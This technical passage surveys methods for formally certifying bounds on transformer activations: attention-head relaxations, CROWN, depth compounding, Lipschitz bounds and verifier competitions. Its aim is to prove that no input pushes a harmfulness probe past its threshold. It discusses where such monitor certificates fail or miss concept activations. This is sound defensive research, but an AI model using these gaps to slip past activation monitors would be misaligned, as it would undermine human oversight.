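The curve's average distance above xy is ⅔, compared with 1 for either plane or any mixture of them. The curve bends downwards everywhere, so every plane that touches it is also a valid bound, and a verifier can optimise the point of contact. But these planes do not have the curve's lower average. The one with the same tilt as 1 + x − y is 1.5 + x − y, which is higher. Touching planes can be steeper than any mixture, which might occasionally help. Huang and colleagues report that their approach verified 85% of the robustness problems that existing methods could not, and that its advantage grew with depth.

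All these methods still bound one product at a time, and they bound softmax separately from the products. They tighten a transformer's bounds but don't guarantee a limit on how loose those bounds can be.

### When one head can be solved exactly

Ataei seeks, for a single head, the largest value of a₁c₁ + … + aₙcₙ as the token vectors vary within given sets. The output can be read along a probe direction. Finding the maximum is NP-hard if the query and a key can both vary within boxes, even with only two tokens.

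The difficulty is in the products. Suppose the first token's attention score is

u₁v₁ + u₁v₂ + u₂v₁ − u₂v₂,

where the u's come from the query, the v's come from the key, and each lies between −1 and 1. Each of the four terms can reach 1, but the total can't exceed 2. If the first three terms are all 1, then all the u's and v's are equal and the last term is −1. With hundreds of coordinates, deciding which terms to sacrifice is as hard as the maximum-cut problem, which asks how to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Ataei completes the construction by setting c₁ = 1, c₂ = 0 and the second token's attention score to 0. The head's output is then the sigmoid of the first attention score. It increases whenever that attention score does, so maximising the output solves the cut problem.

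Approximate bounds can also be hard to compute. Ataei also proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a bound within 1/200 of the output's range for every two-token head of this kind whose attention score varies by 1.12 to 2. These proofs rely on the corners of boxes. If the tokens vary in balls centred on the origin and the c's are fixed, the two-token problem becomes easy. How hard the problem is for balls when there are more keys or the c's vary is an open question.

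If the query is fixed, the exact maximum is easy to compute. The output exceeds a number λ exactly when

e^(s₁)(c₁ − λ) + … + e^(sₙ)(cₙ − λ) > 0,

which follows from multiplying the weighted average by its denominator. With a fixed query, each term depends on one token only, so we can maximise the terms one by one and add up the results. If the total is negative, no input reaches λ. If it is positive, some input exceeds λ. Raising λ always lowers the total, so repeated halving of the interval finds the point where it crosses zero, which is the maximum.

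In the two-token head above, the second token contributes −λ. At λ = 1, the first contributes at most e^(−0.25) × (2 − 1) = 0.779. The largest total is therefore −0.221, so 1 is a certified upper bound. At λ = 0.8 the largest total is 0.135, so some input scores above 0.8. The largest total is zero at λ = 0.876, which is the true maximum score.

The problem is also easy when each position has a list of permitted tokens, even if the query varies. We fix each candidate for the query in turn, solve the problem for the other positions and take the largest answer. For a 20-token prompt with five choices at each position, this means computing about 480 attention scores instead of checking about 10¹⁴ prompts. In the first layer, the largest answer comes from a real prompt, because the vector at each position depends only on the token there. From the second layer on, each vector also depends on earlier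 tokens, so the choices at different positions are no longer independent.

### Keeping the products together

When the query varies, which is the hard case, Ataei builds a relaxation that keeps the link between the attention weights and the tokens. The unknowns are the weights a and the changes u to the token vectors. The relaxation adds a new variable for every product of two unknowns and arranges the products in a matrix. The attention scores are then linear in the matrix entries, and so is the head's output, because it contains only the weights and products of a weight and a token change.

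If the entries are pairwise products of numbers from one list, the matrix has no negative eigenvalues and its rank is one. The relaxation keeps the eigenvalue condition, which defines a convex set, and drops the non-convex rank condition. The eigenvalue condition still constrains the products jointly. For example, the square of the entry for a₁u₁ can't exceed the entry for a₁² times the entry for u₁². Separate ranges for a₁ and u₁ don't include this constraint.

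Softmax requires one more step. Let tⱼ be the logarithm of the weight aⱼ, so tⱼ equals sⱼ minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator. The relaxation replaces the curve aⱼ = e^(tⱼ) with two inequalities. The first, aⱼ ≥ e^(tⱼ), describes the convex region above the curve, which solvers handle exactly using a standard shape called the exponential cone. The second puts aⱼ below the chord joining the two ends of the curve.

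Much of the error comes from the distance between the chord and the curve, which is roughly aⱼr²/8 when tⱼ has a range of width r. This is about 0.5% of the weight when r is 0.2 and about 0.125% when r is 0.1. Because r is proportional to the radius of the input set, this error shrinks with the square of the radius. Ataei proves that the error of the whole bound shrinks at the same rate. The whole bound includes two further errors, which also shrink with the square of the radius. One comes from allowing combinations of query and key changes that no single input can produce, and the other from doing the same for a weight and its own token.

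The output changes roughly in proportion to the radius of the input set, while the error scales with the square of the radius, so halving the radius also halves the error relative to the output's change. An error proportional to the radius would stay a fixed fraction of that change however small the set was. Ataei gives an example in which this relaxation's error shrinks no faster than the square of the radius, so a better analysis of the same method can't improve on that rate.

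Slack in a token's weight can raise the bound only if the token's c is above the head's output. In trained heads, most of the slack is on tokens that receive little attention and have low c, so a measure that ignores c predicts the error poorly.

A numerical solver returns an approximate answer, which can be slightly below the true maximum. In a preliminary run, this happened on at least 230 of 60,154 problems, by up to 0.00066. Ataei therefore computes the final bound from the solver's multipliers in the dual problem. Any permitted multipliers give a valid bound, so inaccurate ones only make it looser. Ataei includes an allowance for rounding in this last calculation, and describes it as generous but not a full proof in interval arithmetic.

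### Results on GPT-2 small

Ataei tested all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small on five ordinary sentences of 19 to 22 tokens. The comparison with other methods used only the first five tokens of each sentence. Every token vector, including the query's, could move within a ball whose radius was a small fraction of the vector's length. The balls surrounded the layer-normalised vectors, so the test covers attention alone.

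The table gives median relative gaps for the 720 head-sentence pairs. The relative gap is the certified bound minus the highest output a search found, divided by the range over which the output can move.

| Method | Radius 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.01 | Time per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 7.2 | 9.1 | 15.3 | 19.2 | not given |
| CROWN | 0.083 | 0.186 | 0.636 | 2.17 | 0.01–0.02 s |
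| α-CROWN | 0.072 | 0.159 | 0.527 | 1.72 | 0.2–0.7 s |
| Greedy bound | 0.205 | 0.213 | 0.233 | 0.269 | milliseconds to seconds |
| Cone certificate | 0.0093 | 0.019 | 0.048 | 0.098 | 22 s (median) |

The greedy bound, also by Ataei, is a certificate that takes less compute. It keeps the constraints on the weights' ranges and sum but lets the c's vary separately. Its error is proportional to the radius, so its relative gap hardly changes with the radius.

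At a radius of 0.01, CROWN's bound exceeds the highest output found by more than twice the distance the output can move, while the cone certificate's bound exceeds it by about a tenth of that distance. The cone certificate was tighter than both CROWN and α-CROWN in every case, including another 2,880 with a fixed query, where the exact maximum is known. With the query fixed and a radius of 0.01, the median relative gaps were 0.113 for CROWN, 0.090 for α-CROWN and 0.022 for the cone certificate. Increasing α-CROWN's optimisation from 20 to 500 rounds changed the median ratio of its gap to the certificate's by less than 0.1%.

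A radius of 0.01 is only 1% of a vector's length, so a ball this small, like those around BERT-tiny's embeddings, probably contains no other token's vector. It can still change the attention considerably. In a larger set of tests, with 5, 9 or 13 tokens per head, the most variable weight could change by a median factor of about 14, according to the certified ranges. The cone certificate's median relative gap in those tests was 0.135 at a radius of 0.01 and 0.212 at 0.02. The guarantee of a squared error has little practical use once the attention can vary this much.

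Splitting the ranges of the attention scores tightens the bounds, as splitting ReLUs does in branch and bound. On one sentence, with heads that attend to five tokens and a radius of 0.01, splitting with a budget of 24 solver runs per head reduced the median relative gap from 0.087 to 0.020.

The computation required is the larger obstacle. At 22 seconds per head, one pass over all 144 heads takes roughly an hour. The median time per head rises to 115 seconds for an input of nine tokens and 382 seconds for thirteen. The matrix gains 193 rows per token, so it would have almost 200,000 rows for GPT-2's full 1,024-token input. Ataei describes a sparser version whose size grows linearly with the number of tokens. The same error bound applies to it, but Ataei does not measure how much accuracy it loses.

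The experiments used each head's own output on the unchanged sentence as the probe direction. The theory covers any direction, but a trained harmfulness probe might give larger or smaller gaps.

### Why separate bounds add up badly

Better slopes can't completely fix CROWN's looseness, because CROWN bounds each nonlinear term separately. Suppose a network computes x² + y², and the point (x, y) lies within distance 1 of the origin, so the maximum is 1. CROWN replaces x² with a straight line that lies above it from −1 to 1. The line must be at least 1 at both ends, so it is also at least 1 in the middle, where x² is 0. The same is true of the line for y², so the two lines add up to at least 2 at the point (0, 0), and the bound is at least 2 whatever their slopes.

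The same argument works for any number of operations. Suppose the input can change by any vector δ of length at most ρ, and the network computes a sum of terms ½κᵢ(gᵢ·δ)², where κᵢ ≥ 0 is the curvature of operation i and gᵢ describes how its input depends on δ. The largest value of gᵢ·δ is ρ‖gᵢ‖. Each line must therefore be at least ½κᵢρ²‖gᵢ‖² in the middle, which gives

certified bound ≥ ½ρ²(κ₁‖g₁‖² + κ₂‖g₂‖² + …).

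This sum takes the worst-case input for each operation separately, but the same δ applies to all of them. Let Q = Σᵢ κᵢgᵢgᵢᵀ. The true maximum is ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue of Q, while the sum above is ½ρ² times all its eigenvalues added together. The ratio of the sum to the true maximum is close to 1 if the operations all respond to the same direction of change, and can be as large as the number of dimensions if they respond to different ones.

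Layer normalisation is close to the worst case for bounding squared terms separately. It divides by the square root of the variance, which is the average of the squared entries after subtracting their mean. If a vector with d entries changes by δ, where δ has length at most ρ, the variance contains a quadratic term equal to the squared length of the mean-centred δ divided by d. The true maximum of this term is ρ²/d. If we bound the d squares separately, each can reach ρ²(1 − 1/d), so the bound on their average is (d − 1)ρ²/d. This is too large by a factor of d − 1, which is 767 in GPT-2 small.

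That factor applies only to the curved term. The variance also has a linear term, which CROWN bounds exactly. For a vector with mean 0 and variance 1, if ρ is 1% of the vector's length, the linear term can raise the variance by 0.02 and the curved term by 0.0001, so the true maximum is 1.0201. Bounding the squares separately increases the curved term's contribution to 0.0767, which gives a bound of about 1.097. If ρ is 10% of the length, the true maximum is 1.21 and the separate bound is about 8.87. Bounding the squares separately is therefore only slightly loose for very small input sets, but becomes very loose as they grow.

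When the possible vectors form a ball of radius ρ, we can avoid this by treating the calculation of a vector's length as one operation, since adding a perturbation δ of length at most ρ can't lengthen a vector by more than ρ. After a few layers, though, the set of possible vectors is no longer a ball, and a verifier like CROWN has only linear bounds on each coordinate.

Some results on other relaxations avoid this problem by changing the model. The standard models that Liu, Zhang and Zhao tested leave the variance out of normalisation, so its remaining steps are linear. The models of Rezazadeh and Davoodi have one block and no layer normalisation. Their gains on attention may be smaller in a network where normalisation is the main source of looseness.

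Ataei measured the effect on real GPT-2 layers. Ataei varied one token vector at the input of a layer, within a radius of 0.05% to 0.2% of the vector's length, and followed the change through that layer to an attention head in the next. Ataei then subtracted the best linear approximation, leaving only the curved remainder.

Over 132 combinations of block, head and radius, the calculation predicted that separate bounds would overstate the remainder by a median factor of 140 (range 33 to 722). A factor of about 11 came from operations that respond to different directions, as in the variance example. Another factor of about 14 arose because terms with opposite signs could not cancel and because the two inputs of a product often respond to different changes. The feed-forward part's activation function and the products of attention weights and values accounted for most of the total.

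The prediction held up well when Ataei ran CROWN on the same remainders. At the two smaller radii, CROWN's bound was 1.26 to 2.34 times the predicted sum, somewhat looser than the theory requires. The rank correlation between predicted and measured looseness was 0.98. This is strong evidence that adding separate maxima is the main cause of the looseness on these remainders, although the evidence comes from a single small model.

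Overstating the remainder by a factor of 140 loosens the whole bound by a smaller factor, because at these radii the linear part of the change is usually much larger than the remainder, and bound propagation can follow the linear part accurately. But the remainder grows with the square of the radius, and the overstated result becomes the input range for the next block. The cone relaxation avoids this overstatement within one head. A certificate for a probe several layers into the model would require linking the operations of a whole block in the same way, which Ataei leaves for future work.

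## How the bounds loosen with depth and model size

When a verifier overestimates the range of outputs one layer can produce, it passes that enlarged set to the next layer. The next layer can amplify the error, and the verifier adds more when it bounds that layer's output. Certifying a probe many layers into a model is therefore harder than results for single attention heads and single blocks suggest.

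### How slack compounds

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, illustrate the problem with a step that replaces two numbers with their sum and their difference. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1. Applying the step twice gives

(x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ and (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂,

so both results lie between −2 and 2. Interval propagation treats the sum and the difference as unrelated numbers between −2 and 2, so after the second step it gives −4 to 4, which is twice the true width.

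We can build a deep network from this example by letting each layer apply the step twice and then halve the results. Such a layer outputs exactly the numbers that went in, so the true range stays at −1 to 1 however many layers there are. The interval bound doubles at every layer. It reaches ±4,096 after 12 layers, the depth of GPT-2 small, and about ±2.8 × 10¹⁴ after 48, the depth of the largest GPT-2. Small differences in the factor per layer make an enormous difference in a deep model:

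| Looseness per layer | After 12 layers | After 48 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.1 | 97 |
| 1.5 | 130 | 2.8 × 10⁸ |
| 2 | 4,096 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |

Suppose a prompt scores 1 below the probe's threshold, and the verifier bounds the change in score by the radius of the input ball times the factor in the last row. With 12 layers, the verifier can certify a ball of radius up to 0.00024. With 48 layers, the limit is about 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁵. Near 1, 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so a computer using them could not represent a second input in that ball.

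CROWN would get this example exactly right, because it multiplies the linear steps together before it bounds anything. Its errors come from the nonlinear operations, and later layers stretch them in the same way. If layer i adds an error eᵢ and layer j can stretch a change by a factor Lⱼ, the total error after n layers can be as large as

e₁L₂L₃…Lₙ + e₂L₃…Lₙ + … + eₙ.

If each of n layers doubles the error it receives and adds a new error e, the total error is (2ⁿ − 1)e, and more than half of it comes from the first layer.

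Layer normalisation limits the growth because its output has a fixed length for any input. A bound that has reached this limit is stable but carries no information about the input set. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* reports what looks like a case of this on an artificial transformer with 265,000 parameters. The certified output range had a width of 233.1 for an input radius of 0.01 and 234.3 for a radius of 0.10. The paper reports that this range is about five times tighter than the interval bound. But a tenfold larger input set should allow the output to vary more, so both bounds probably reflect normalisation's limit.

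### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz constant measures how much a function can stretch distances. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for every x and y.

If the part of the model before the probe has constant L, moving the input by at most ρ changes a linear probe's score by at most ‖w‖Lρ. The claim therefore holds whenever

w·h(x₀) + b + ‖w‖Lρ < t.

For a stack of layers, we can take L to be the product of the layers' constants. This takes little compute, since it needs only one number per layer, but it assumes that the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most.

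*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* calculates these factors for a trained transformer with four layers, four tokens and only eight numbers per activation. The factors are 20.3, 9.4, 11.6 and 25.7, and their product is about 57,000. With the same average factor, the bound would be about 2 × 10¹⁴ for a 12-layer model and about 10⁵⁷ for a 48-layer model.

The paper uses the product to limit how far a stack of layers can depart from its linear approximation at the original input. It also estimates the same quantity from sampled inputs, with a safety margin of 50%. At a radius of 0.005, the two compare as follows:

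| Layers in the stack | Bound from the product | Estimate from samples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 | 0.0046 | 250 |
| 2 | 10.74 | 0.013 | 830 |
| 3 | 124.68 | 0.061 | 2,000 |

Sampling can miss the worst case, so the true ratios may be smaller, but the last two bounds are still almost certainly useless. No coordinate can vary by more than about 5.3 in total if each layer ends with layer normalisation, as in the paper's two-layer model, and the learned gains are close to 1.

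Even the factors between 9 and 26 may be too low, and they presumably hold only for inputs that are not close to vectors whose entries are almost equal. Layer normalisation divides by the square root of the variance plus a small constant, typically 10⁻⁵. When a vector's entries are almost equal, the variance is close to zero, so the operation can multiply a small change by as much as 1/√(10⁻⁵), or about 316.

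A developer could train the model to have small factors instead. If a layer adds f(x) to the residual stream x, and f has constant K, the layer's factor can be as high as 1 + K. Keeping the product below 10 requires an average K of about 0.21 in a 12-layer model and 0.05 in a 48-layer one. Each layer could then make only small adjustments, and ordinary layer normalisation would have to be replaced or followed by very small weights. Such a model would probably be less capable.

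Measurements of the tradeoff are clearer for certified training, a related method that puts a verifier's bounds into the training objective. Ladner and colleagues list results for image classifiers trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network trained to tolerate changes of 2/255 to every pixel value classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and a verifier certified 66.0%. When the same design was trained for changes of 8/255, accuracy fell to 57.2% and the certified share to 35.5%.

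Widening the first network raised its accuracy to 85.4% but lowered the certified share to 60.3%. Nearly all of the loss came from the verifier running out of time, which happened on 14.3% of the images, compared with 6.6% for the narrower network. So a larger model can be better at its task but harder to certify, even when its developer trained it for certification. A language model might lose more or less accuracy than these classifiers did.

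### Carrying sets through GPT-2

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* also tries to carry sets of activations through pretrained language models. It checks whether the token that receives the most attention from a given head, at a given position, stays the same for every input in a small ball around a prompt. Although this property differs from a probe score, verifying either one requires describing the set of possible activations several layers into the model, where most of the looseness arises.

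The method represents a set as a constrained polynomial zonotope. Unlike an ordinary zonotope, it allows products of the variables, such as β₁β₂, so it can represent the product of a query and a key exactly. The constraints are equations that the variables must satisfy, such as the attention weights summing to 1.

For example, suppose the query is a single number q = 2 + β, where β is between −1 and 1, and two tokens have keys 2 and 1. Their attention scores are 4 + 2β, which ranges from 2 to 6, and 2 + β, which ranges from 1 to 3. These ranges overlap, so the intervals alone don't show which token receives more attention. But the first score exceeds the second by 2 + β, which is at least 1, so the first token always receives more attention. This conclusion doesn't require bounding softmax, because a higher score always gives a higher weight.

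But these descriptions grow quickly. Multiplying a set with h₁ terms by one with h₂ terms produces h₁h₂ terms, and the next attention layer multiplies the results again. To keep the calculation manageable, the verifier has to merge most of the terms into plain error ranges, which discards the relationships that made the method precise.

Carrying the set through the four-layer artificial model layer by layer soon failed. At a radius of 0.005, the method certified 12.5% of cases in the third layer and none in the fourth, and at a radius of 0.01, it certified none in either. On GPT-2 small, it certified nothing in the second layer.

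The paper's remedy is to treat all the earlier layers as one function and linearise it once. It computes the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of every activation entry with respect to every embedding entry, and writes

h(x₀ + δ) = h(x₀) + Jδ + r,

where r is the part that the linear approximation misses. This description doesn't get longer with depth. All the tokens also share the same δ, so changes in a query and a key can still cancel. On the artificial model, this raised the rates at a radius of 0.005 to 95% in the third layer and 85% in the fourth. It was also about 23 times faster.

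However, the method avoids compounding largely because it estimates r from 30 sampled points instead of bounding it. Past the first layer, its "certified" rates are therefore estimates of what a proof might achieve. In the fourth layer, at a radius of 0.005, the method certified 34 of 40 cases, while a search found violations in 8 of 40. If these were the same 40 cases, at least two of the certificates were false.

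A similar conflict appears in GPT-2's first layer, where the paper also tests whether attention to a chosen token stays above a minimum. At a radius of 0.005, the method certified 85.4% of cases, but the search found violations in all but 44.8%. The paper attributes the difference to violations the search found in certified cases, which a sound method would not have certified.

The results for the top token on pretrained models do not contain this contradiction. The table below gives the percentage of cases certified, with an upper limit from the search. The paper numbers layers from 0, so its "layer 1" is the second layer.

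| Model and layer | Radius | New method | Intervals | CROWN | Upper limit from search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, second | 0.002 | 92.5 | 3.8 | 51.2 | 95.0 |
| GPT-2 small, first | 0.001 | 70.2 | 52.3 | 43.5 | 72.7 |
| GPT-2 small, second | 0.001 | 47.9 | 26.9 | 0.2 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 small, third | 0.001 | 27.1 | 21.9 | 4.2 | 62.5 |
| GPT-2 medium, second | 0.0005 | 41.1 | 10.7 | 0.8 | 90.9 |
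| GPT-2 medium, second | 0.001 | 13.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 83.1 |

In the first three of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, the method certified 97%, 61% and 43% of the possible cases. The paper describes the gap between the certified share and the upper limit as comparable in the second and third layers, because it widened only from 30 to 35 percentage points. But the upper limit also fell, and by the third layer the method was only slightly ahead of intervals. The third-layer result comes from a single sentence, so it is weak evidence of a trend.

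Model size has a similar effect. At the same input radius, the rate was 47.9% for GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and 13.5% for GPT-2 medium (355 million). Halving the radius for GPT-2 medium raised its rate to 41.1%. Each sample took about 2,700 seconds on GPT-2 medium. For GPT-2 small, the paper's main table gives about 22 seconds and its appendix about 220. All the GPT-2 samples were eight tokens long, and the input balls were far too small to contain a different token.

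The paper attributes much of the gap to the Jacobian. The method keeps the 128 largest of the matrix's 6,144 columns for GPT-2 small, and 128 of 8,192 for GPT-2 medium, and moves the rest into the error term. Keeping more columns might help, but the paper doesn't test this on GPT-2. In a test of BERT-tiny's final output, keeping 1,024 columns instead of 32 lowered the certified rate from 96.7% to 90%.

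CROWN performs poorly here because of the version used. An attention score in GPT-2 is a sum of 64 products, and this version bounds each product separately. The interval method first combines the query and key matrices, so terms of opposite sign can cancel. In Ataei's tests on single GPT-2 heads, CROWN's bounds were far tighter than interval bounds.

The paper also follows GPT-2 small through all 12 layers to the output to check whether the most likely next token stays the same. At a radius of 0.002, it reports that the token stayed ahead of the 19 next most likely tokens in 45 of 50 cases (90%), a figure it infers from other results. The rate fell to 40% when the comparison covered the full vocabulary. For the remaining 50,237 tokens, the method uses a cruder bound that multiplies the length of the token's output vector by the largest expected change in the final activation, ignoring the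 direction of that change.

A linear probe is closer to the first comparison, because its direction w is known and one Jacobian row is enough. The 90% is therefore encouraging. It shows that the output was nearly linear on these small balls, at least at the points the method sampled, but it doesn't show that sets can be carried accurately through 12 layers.

### What general tools can verify

VNN-COMP, the field's annual contest, shows more broadly what verifiers can do. According to Ladner and colleagues, eleven teams entered thirteen tools in 2026. The regular track had 24 sets of problems, and each tool ran on a single machine, usually with one graphics processor. The best tool on each set received 100 points, so the maximum score was 2,400.

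| Place | Tool | Score | Problems solved, of 3,373 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 |

The winner, which combines CROWN, optimised slopes and branch and bound, solved 94% of the problems. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, solved 46%. It searches for a counterexample and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. Vibecheck, built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came close to winning.

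These success rates depend on the choice of problems, since contestants propose problems that tools have some chance of solving within the time limit. Four of the sets show the range:

| Problem set | Network | Parameters | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | Convolutional image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Challenging Certified Training | Image classifiers trained for certification | Not given | 38 of 60 |
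| ViT | Image transformers with two or three layers | 68,000–76,000 | At least 117 of 200 |
| safeNLP | Sentence classifiers with one hidden layer | About 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |

VGGNet16 has more parameters than GPT-2 small, so a large number of weights doesn't by itself prevent verification. Its verification problems range from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. Its nonlinear operations are all simple ones such as ReLUs, and it has no attention or layer normalisation.

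The transformers in the contest are more than a thousand times smaller. Their designers reduced the number of layers and heads to make verification feasible. They also replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which uses fixed constants after training and so becomes a linear step. The contest's totals leave 189 solved problems for this set and an object-detection set with 72 problems, so at least 117 of the solved problems belong to this set. The designers had removed the easiest cases and those with known counterexamples, so the success rate on ordinary images could be higher. Another set contains image generators with up to 68 million parameters, including some transformers, but only five input numbers vary.

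safeNLP is the set closest to the present subject. A language model turns a sentence into a vector, and a small network classifies the vector. For each sentence, the designers drew a box around the vectors of several rewordings and asked whether the network gives the correct class everywhere in the box. The two leading tools settled every case: 418 boxes were safe and 662 contained a misclassified point. The proof starts from the vectors, so it doesn't establish that the language model would map a new rewording into the box.

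### Splitting the work across GPUs

A verifier can also fail because it runs out of memory. It has to store the model's weights, the coefficients of its linear bounds, and the slopes of the bounding lines if it optimises them. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested two ways of dividing this data between two graphics processors.

The first, tensor parallelism, splits both the weights and the coefficients. On a network with one very wide hidden layer, it reduced peak memory per processor from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. But computing CROWN's ranges for ReLUs inside the split parts would have required a lot of communication, so the program used intervals there. The bounds remained sound and became looser as the network got deeper:

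| Digit classifier | Largest change in a bound |
|---|---|
| 256 × 2 | 0.00000006 |
| 256 × 4 | 5.64 |
| 256 × 6 | 792 |

The second number in each name indicates depth. The added looseness was 140 times larger in the third classifier than in the second. In the shallowest classifier, no ReLU inside the split part needed its own range, so the only difference was rounding error. These results directly measure slack compounding, although replacing CROWN's ranges with intervals is an especially damaging approximation.

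The second method, fully sharded data parallelism, splits only the stored weights. It assembles each layer's full weight matrix when needed, then discards it. The arithmetic is the same as on one processor, and the bounds matched exactly in every test. For networks with layers at least 4,096 wide, peak memory fell by about a third or slightly more.

This saving disappeared when the verifier used branch and bound with optimised slopes. Each slope is specific to one ReLU, one bounded quantity and one branch, so there can be far more slopes than weights. One digit classifier had about 1.5 megabytes of weights and 1.5 gigabytes of slopes. Splitting its weights saved no memory, and communication added about 4 megabytes. A two-layer image transformer with 0.3 megabytes of weights needed about 1 gigabyte per processor.

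Distributing the slopes as well would let larger networks fit in memory, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin name this as the next step. More memory would also let a verifier process more branches at once. But fitting a model into memory doesn't tighten its bounds. At best, the sharded calculation returns the same bound as a single processor with enough memory, so adding processors can't make a vacuous bound useful.

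### Verifying only a small part

One way around these limits is to design a system so that only a small part needs a proof. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) does this for robots. A large model, the controller, reads camera images and instructions and produces a short context vector. A small network, the safety module, combines this vector with readings from simple sensors, such as distances to nearby obstacles, and chooses the action. The module has two layers of 32 units, or roughly 2,000 parameters in the indoor-navigation version.

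The safety requirement refers only to the sensors and the action, such as not moving forward when an obstacle is close and directly ahead. The last step of the controller limits every entry of the context vector to the range −1 to 1, and the proof has to hold for every vector in that range. It therefore covers cases where the controller misreads the image or misunderstands the instruction. This is the same strategy as letting an attacker choose all the embeddings, except that here the entries are bounded and the network that takes the vector as input is tiny.

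The verification tool divides the module's inputs into a certified region and a remainder. It guarantees, with a chosen probability, that at most a chosen fraction of the certified region violates the requirement. Outside this region, a separate program called a shield checks each action while the robot runs and replaces unsafe ones. Corsi and colleagues report no safety violations in their three simulated environments with the shield in place.

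This design proves nothing about the large model. The controller can send the robot to the wrong room or ignore its instructions, as long as the robot doesn't break a rule that can be written in terms of sensor readings. The certificate also assumes that the sensors are accurate. If the laser doesn't detect a glass obstacle, the module can satisfy its requirement and still drive the robot into it.

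The strategy doesn't carry over easily to probes, because there is no independent sensor for harmful intent. The probe is already small, and the hard part is determining which activations the large model can produce. If we replaced the model with a box containing every activation of ordinary size, the box would usually include flagged points, so the claim would be false for the box.

A developer could still use the idea for a different claim. Suppose a small program blocks an AI agent from sending an email whenever the probe's score reaches the threshold. It should be easy to prove that the agent never sends an email with a flagged activation. This would be useful, but it would not rule out inputs that cause flagged activations.

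### The distance to current models

The larger gpt-oss model has about 120 billion parameters, nearly 1,000 times as many as GPT-2 small and more than a million times as many as the image transformers in the contest. It has 36 layers and accepts up to 131,072 tokens, while the GPT-2 experiments on attention reached the third layer and used eight tokens. The leading commercial models of late 2026 are probably larger, but their developers generally don't publish the sizes.

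Some of the calculation would scale to such a model. For a linear probe, one backward pass can compute the gradient of the score, which gives the first-order effect of every embedding entry, so the full Jacobian isn't needed. At the full input length, the gradient would have about 377 million entries, which is manageable.

The error term r is the obstacle, because a proof requires an upper limit on everything the gradient misses, for all inputs in the set and through every layer before the probe. On a four-layer model with eight numbers per activation, the available limit was already hundreds to thousands of times larger than the sampled estimate.

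## Concepts that do not occupy a convex region

Even an exact bound on the probe's score is of limited use if the flagged region doesn't match the concept. The half-spaces, boxes and balls that a monitor might flag are all convex. If the activations that carry a concept lie along a curve or in several separate clusters, a convex region can miss some of them or include activations that don't carry the concept.

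If the flagged region is too small, a certificate can be correct even though some inputs produce activations that contain the concept but fall outside the region. Enlarging the region to include every activation with the concept may also include harmless activations. If harmless inputs can produce those activations, the claim that no input reaches the region is false and cannot be proved. An oversized region is at least easy to notice because it prevents certification, while a region that is too small can go unnoticed because certification may still succeed.

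### An example on a circle

Suppose activations have two coordinates and always lie on a circle of radius 1, so that h = (cos θ, sin θ) for some angle θ. The concept is present when θ is within 20° of either 0° or 180°. These two arcs take up 80° of the circle, and the remaining 280° are harmless.

A half-space flags a single unbroken arc of the circle, so one that contains both concept arcs must also contain one of the 140° gaps between them. The tightest such half-space is h₂ ≥ −0.342 (or its mirror image), which flags every concept activation and half of the harmless ones.

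We can use two half-spaces instead, h₁ ≥ 0.940 and h₁ ≤ −0.940, where 0.940 is the cosine of 20°. On the circle, they flag only the two concept arcs. The verifier must then prove separately that the largest value of h₁ is below 0.940 and that the smallest is above −0.940.

The table compares these regions on two input sets. It also includes h₁ ≥ 0.940 alone, which a developer might choose after collecting examples from only one of the arcs.

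| Flagged region | Harmless inputs, from 60° to 120° | Inputs with the concept, from 170° to 190° |
|---|---|---|
| h₂ ≥ −0.342 | Refuted | Refuted |
| h₁ ≥ 0.940 | Certified | Certified |
| h₁ ≥ 0.940 or h₁ ≤ −0.940 | Certified | Refuted |

The large half-space prevents certification of the harmless inputs. The small one allows a certificate for inputs that all carry the concept, and the margin is wide because their h₁ never exceeds −0.985.

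A two-dimensional example can overstate the problem. Suppose the model also computes a third coordinate, h₃ = cos 2θ. The single half-space h₃ ≥ 0.766 then flags exactly the two concept arcs. More generally, if the centres of m clusters spread over m − 1 dimensions, a half-space can separate any group of the centres from the rest. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so a linear probe can sometimes detect a curved or scattered concept.

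### What a convex enclosure costs

Intervals, zonotopes and CROWN all enclose the reachable set H in a convex set, which has to contain the convex hull of H. (The polynomial zonotopes used on GPT-2 are an exception, since they need not be convex.) For a linear probe, using the hull in place of H costs nothing. Every point in the hull is a weighted average

h = λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂ + … + λₘpₘ

of reachable activations p₁, …, pₘ, with weights that are never negative and sum to 1. Its score is the same weighted average of their scores,

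w·h + b = λ₁(w·p₁ + b) + … + λₘ(w·pₘ + b),

so it can't exceed the largest of them. The maximum over the hull is therefore the same as the maximum over H, however curved or scattered H is. This applies only at the layer that the probe reads. Replacing the token embeddings with their hull at the input can still loosen the bound, because the layers in between are not linear.

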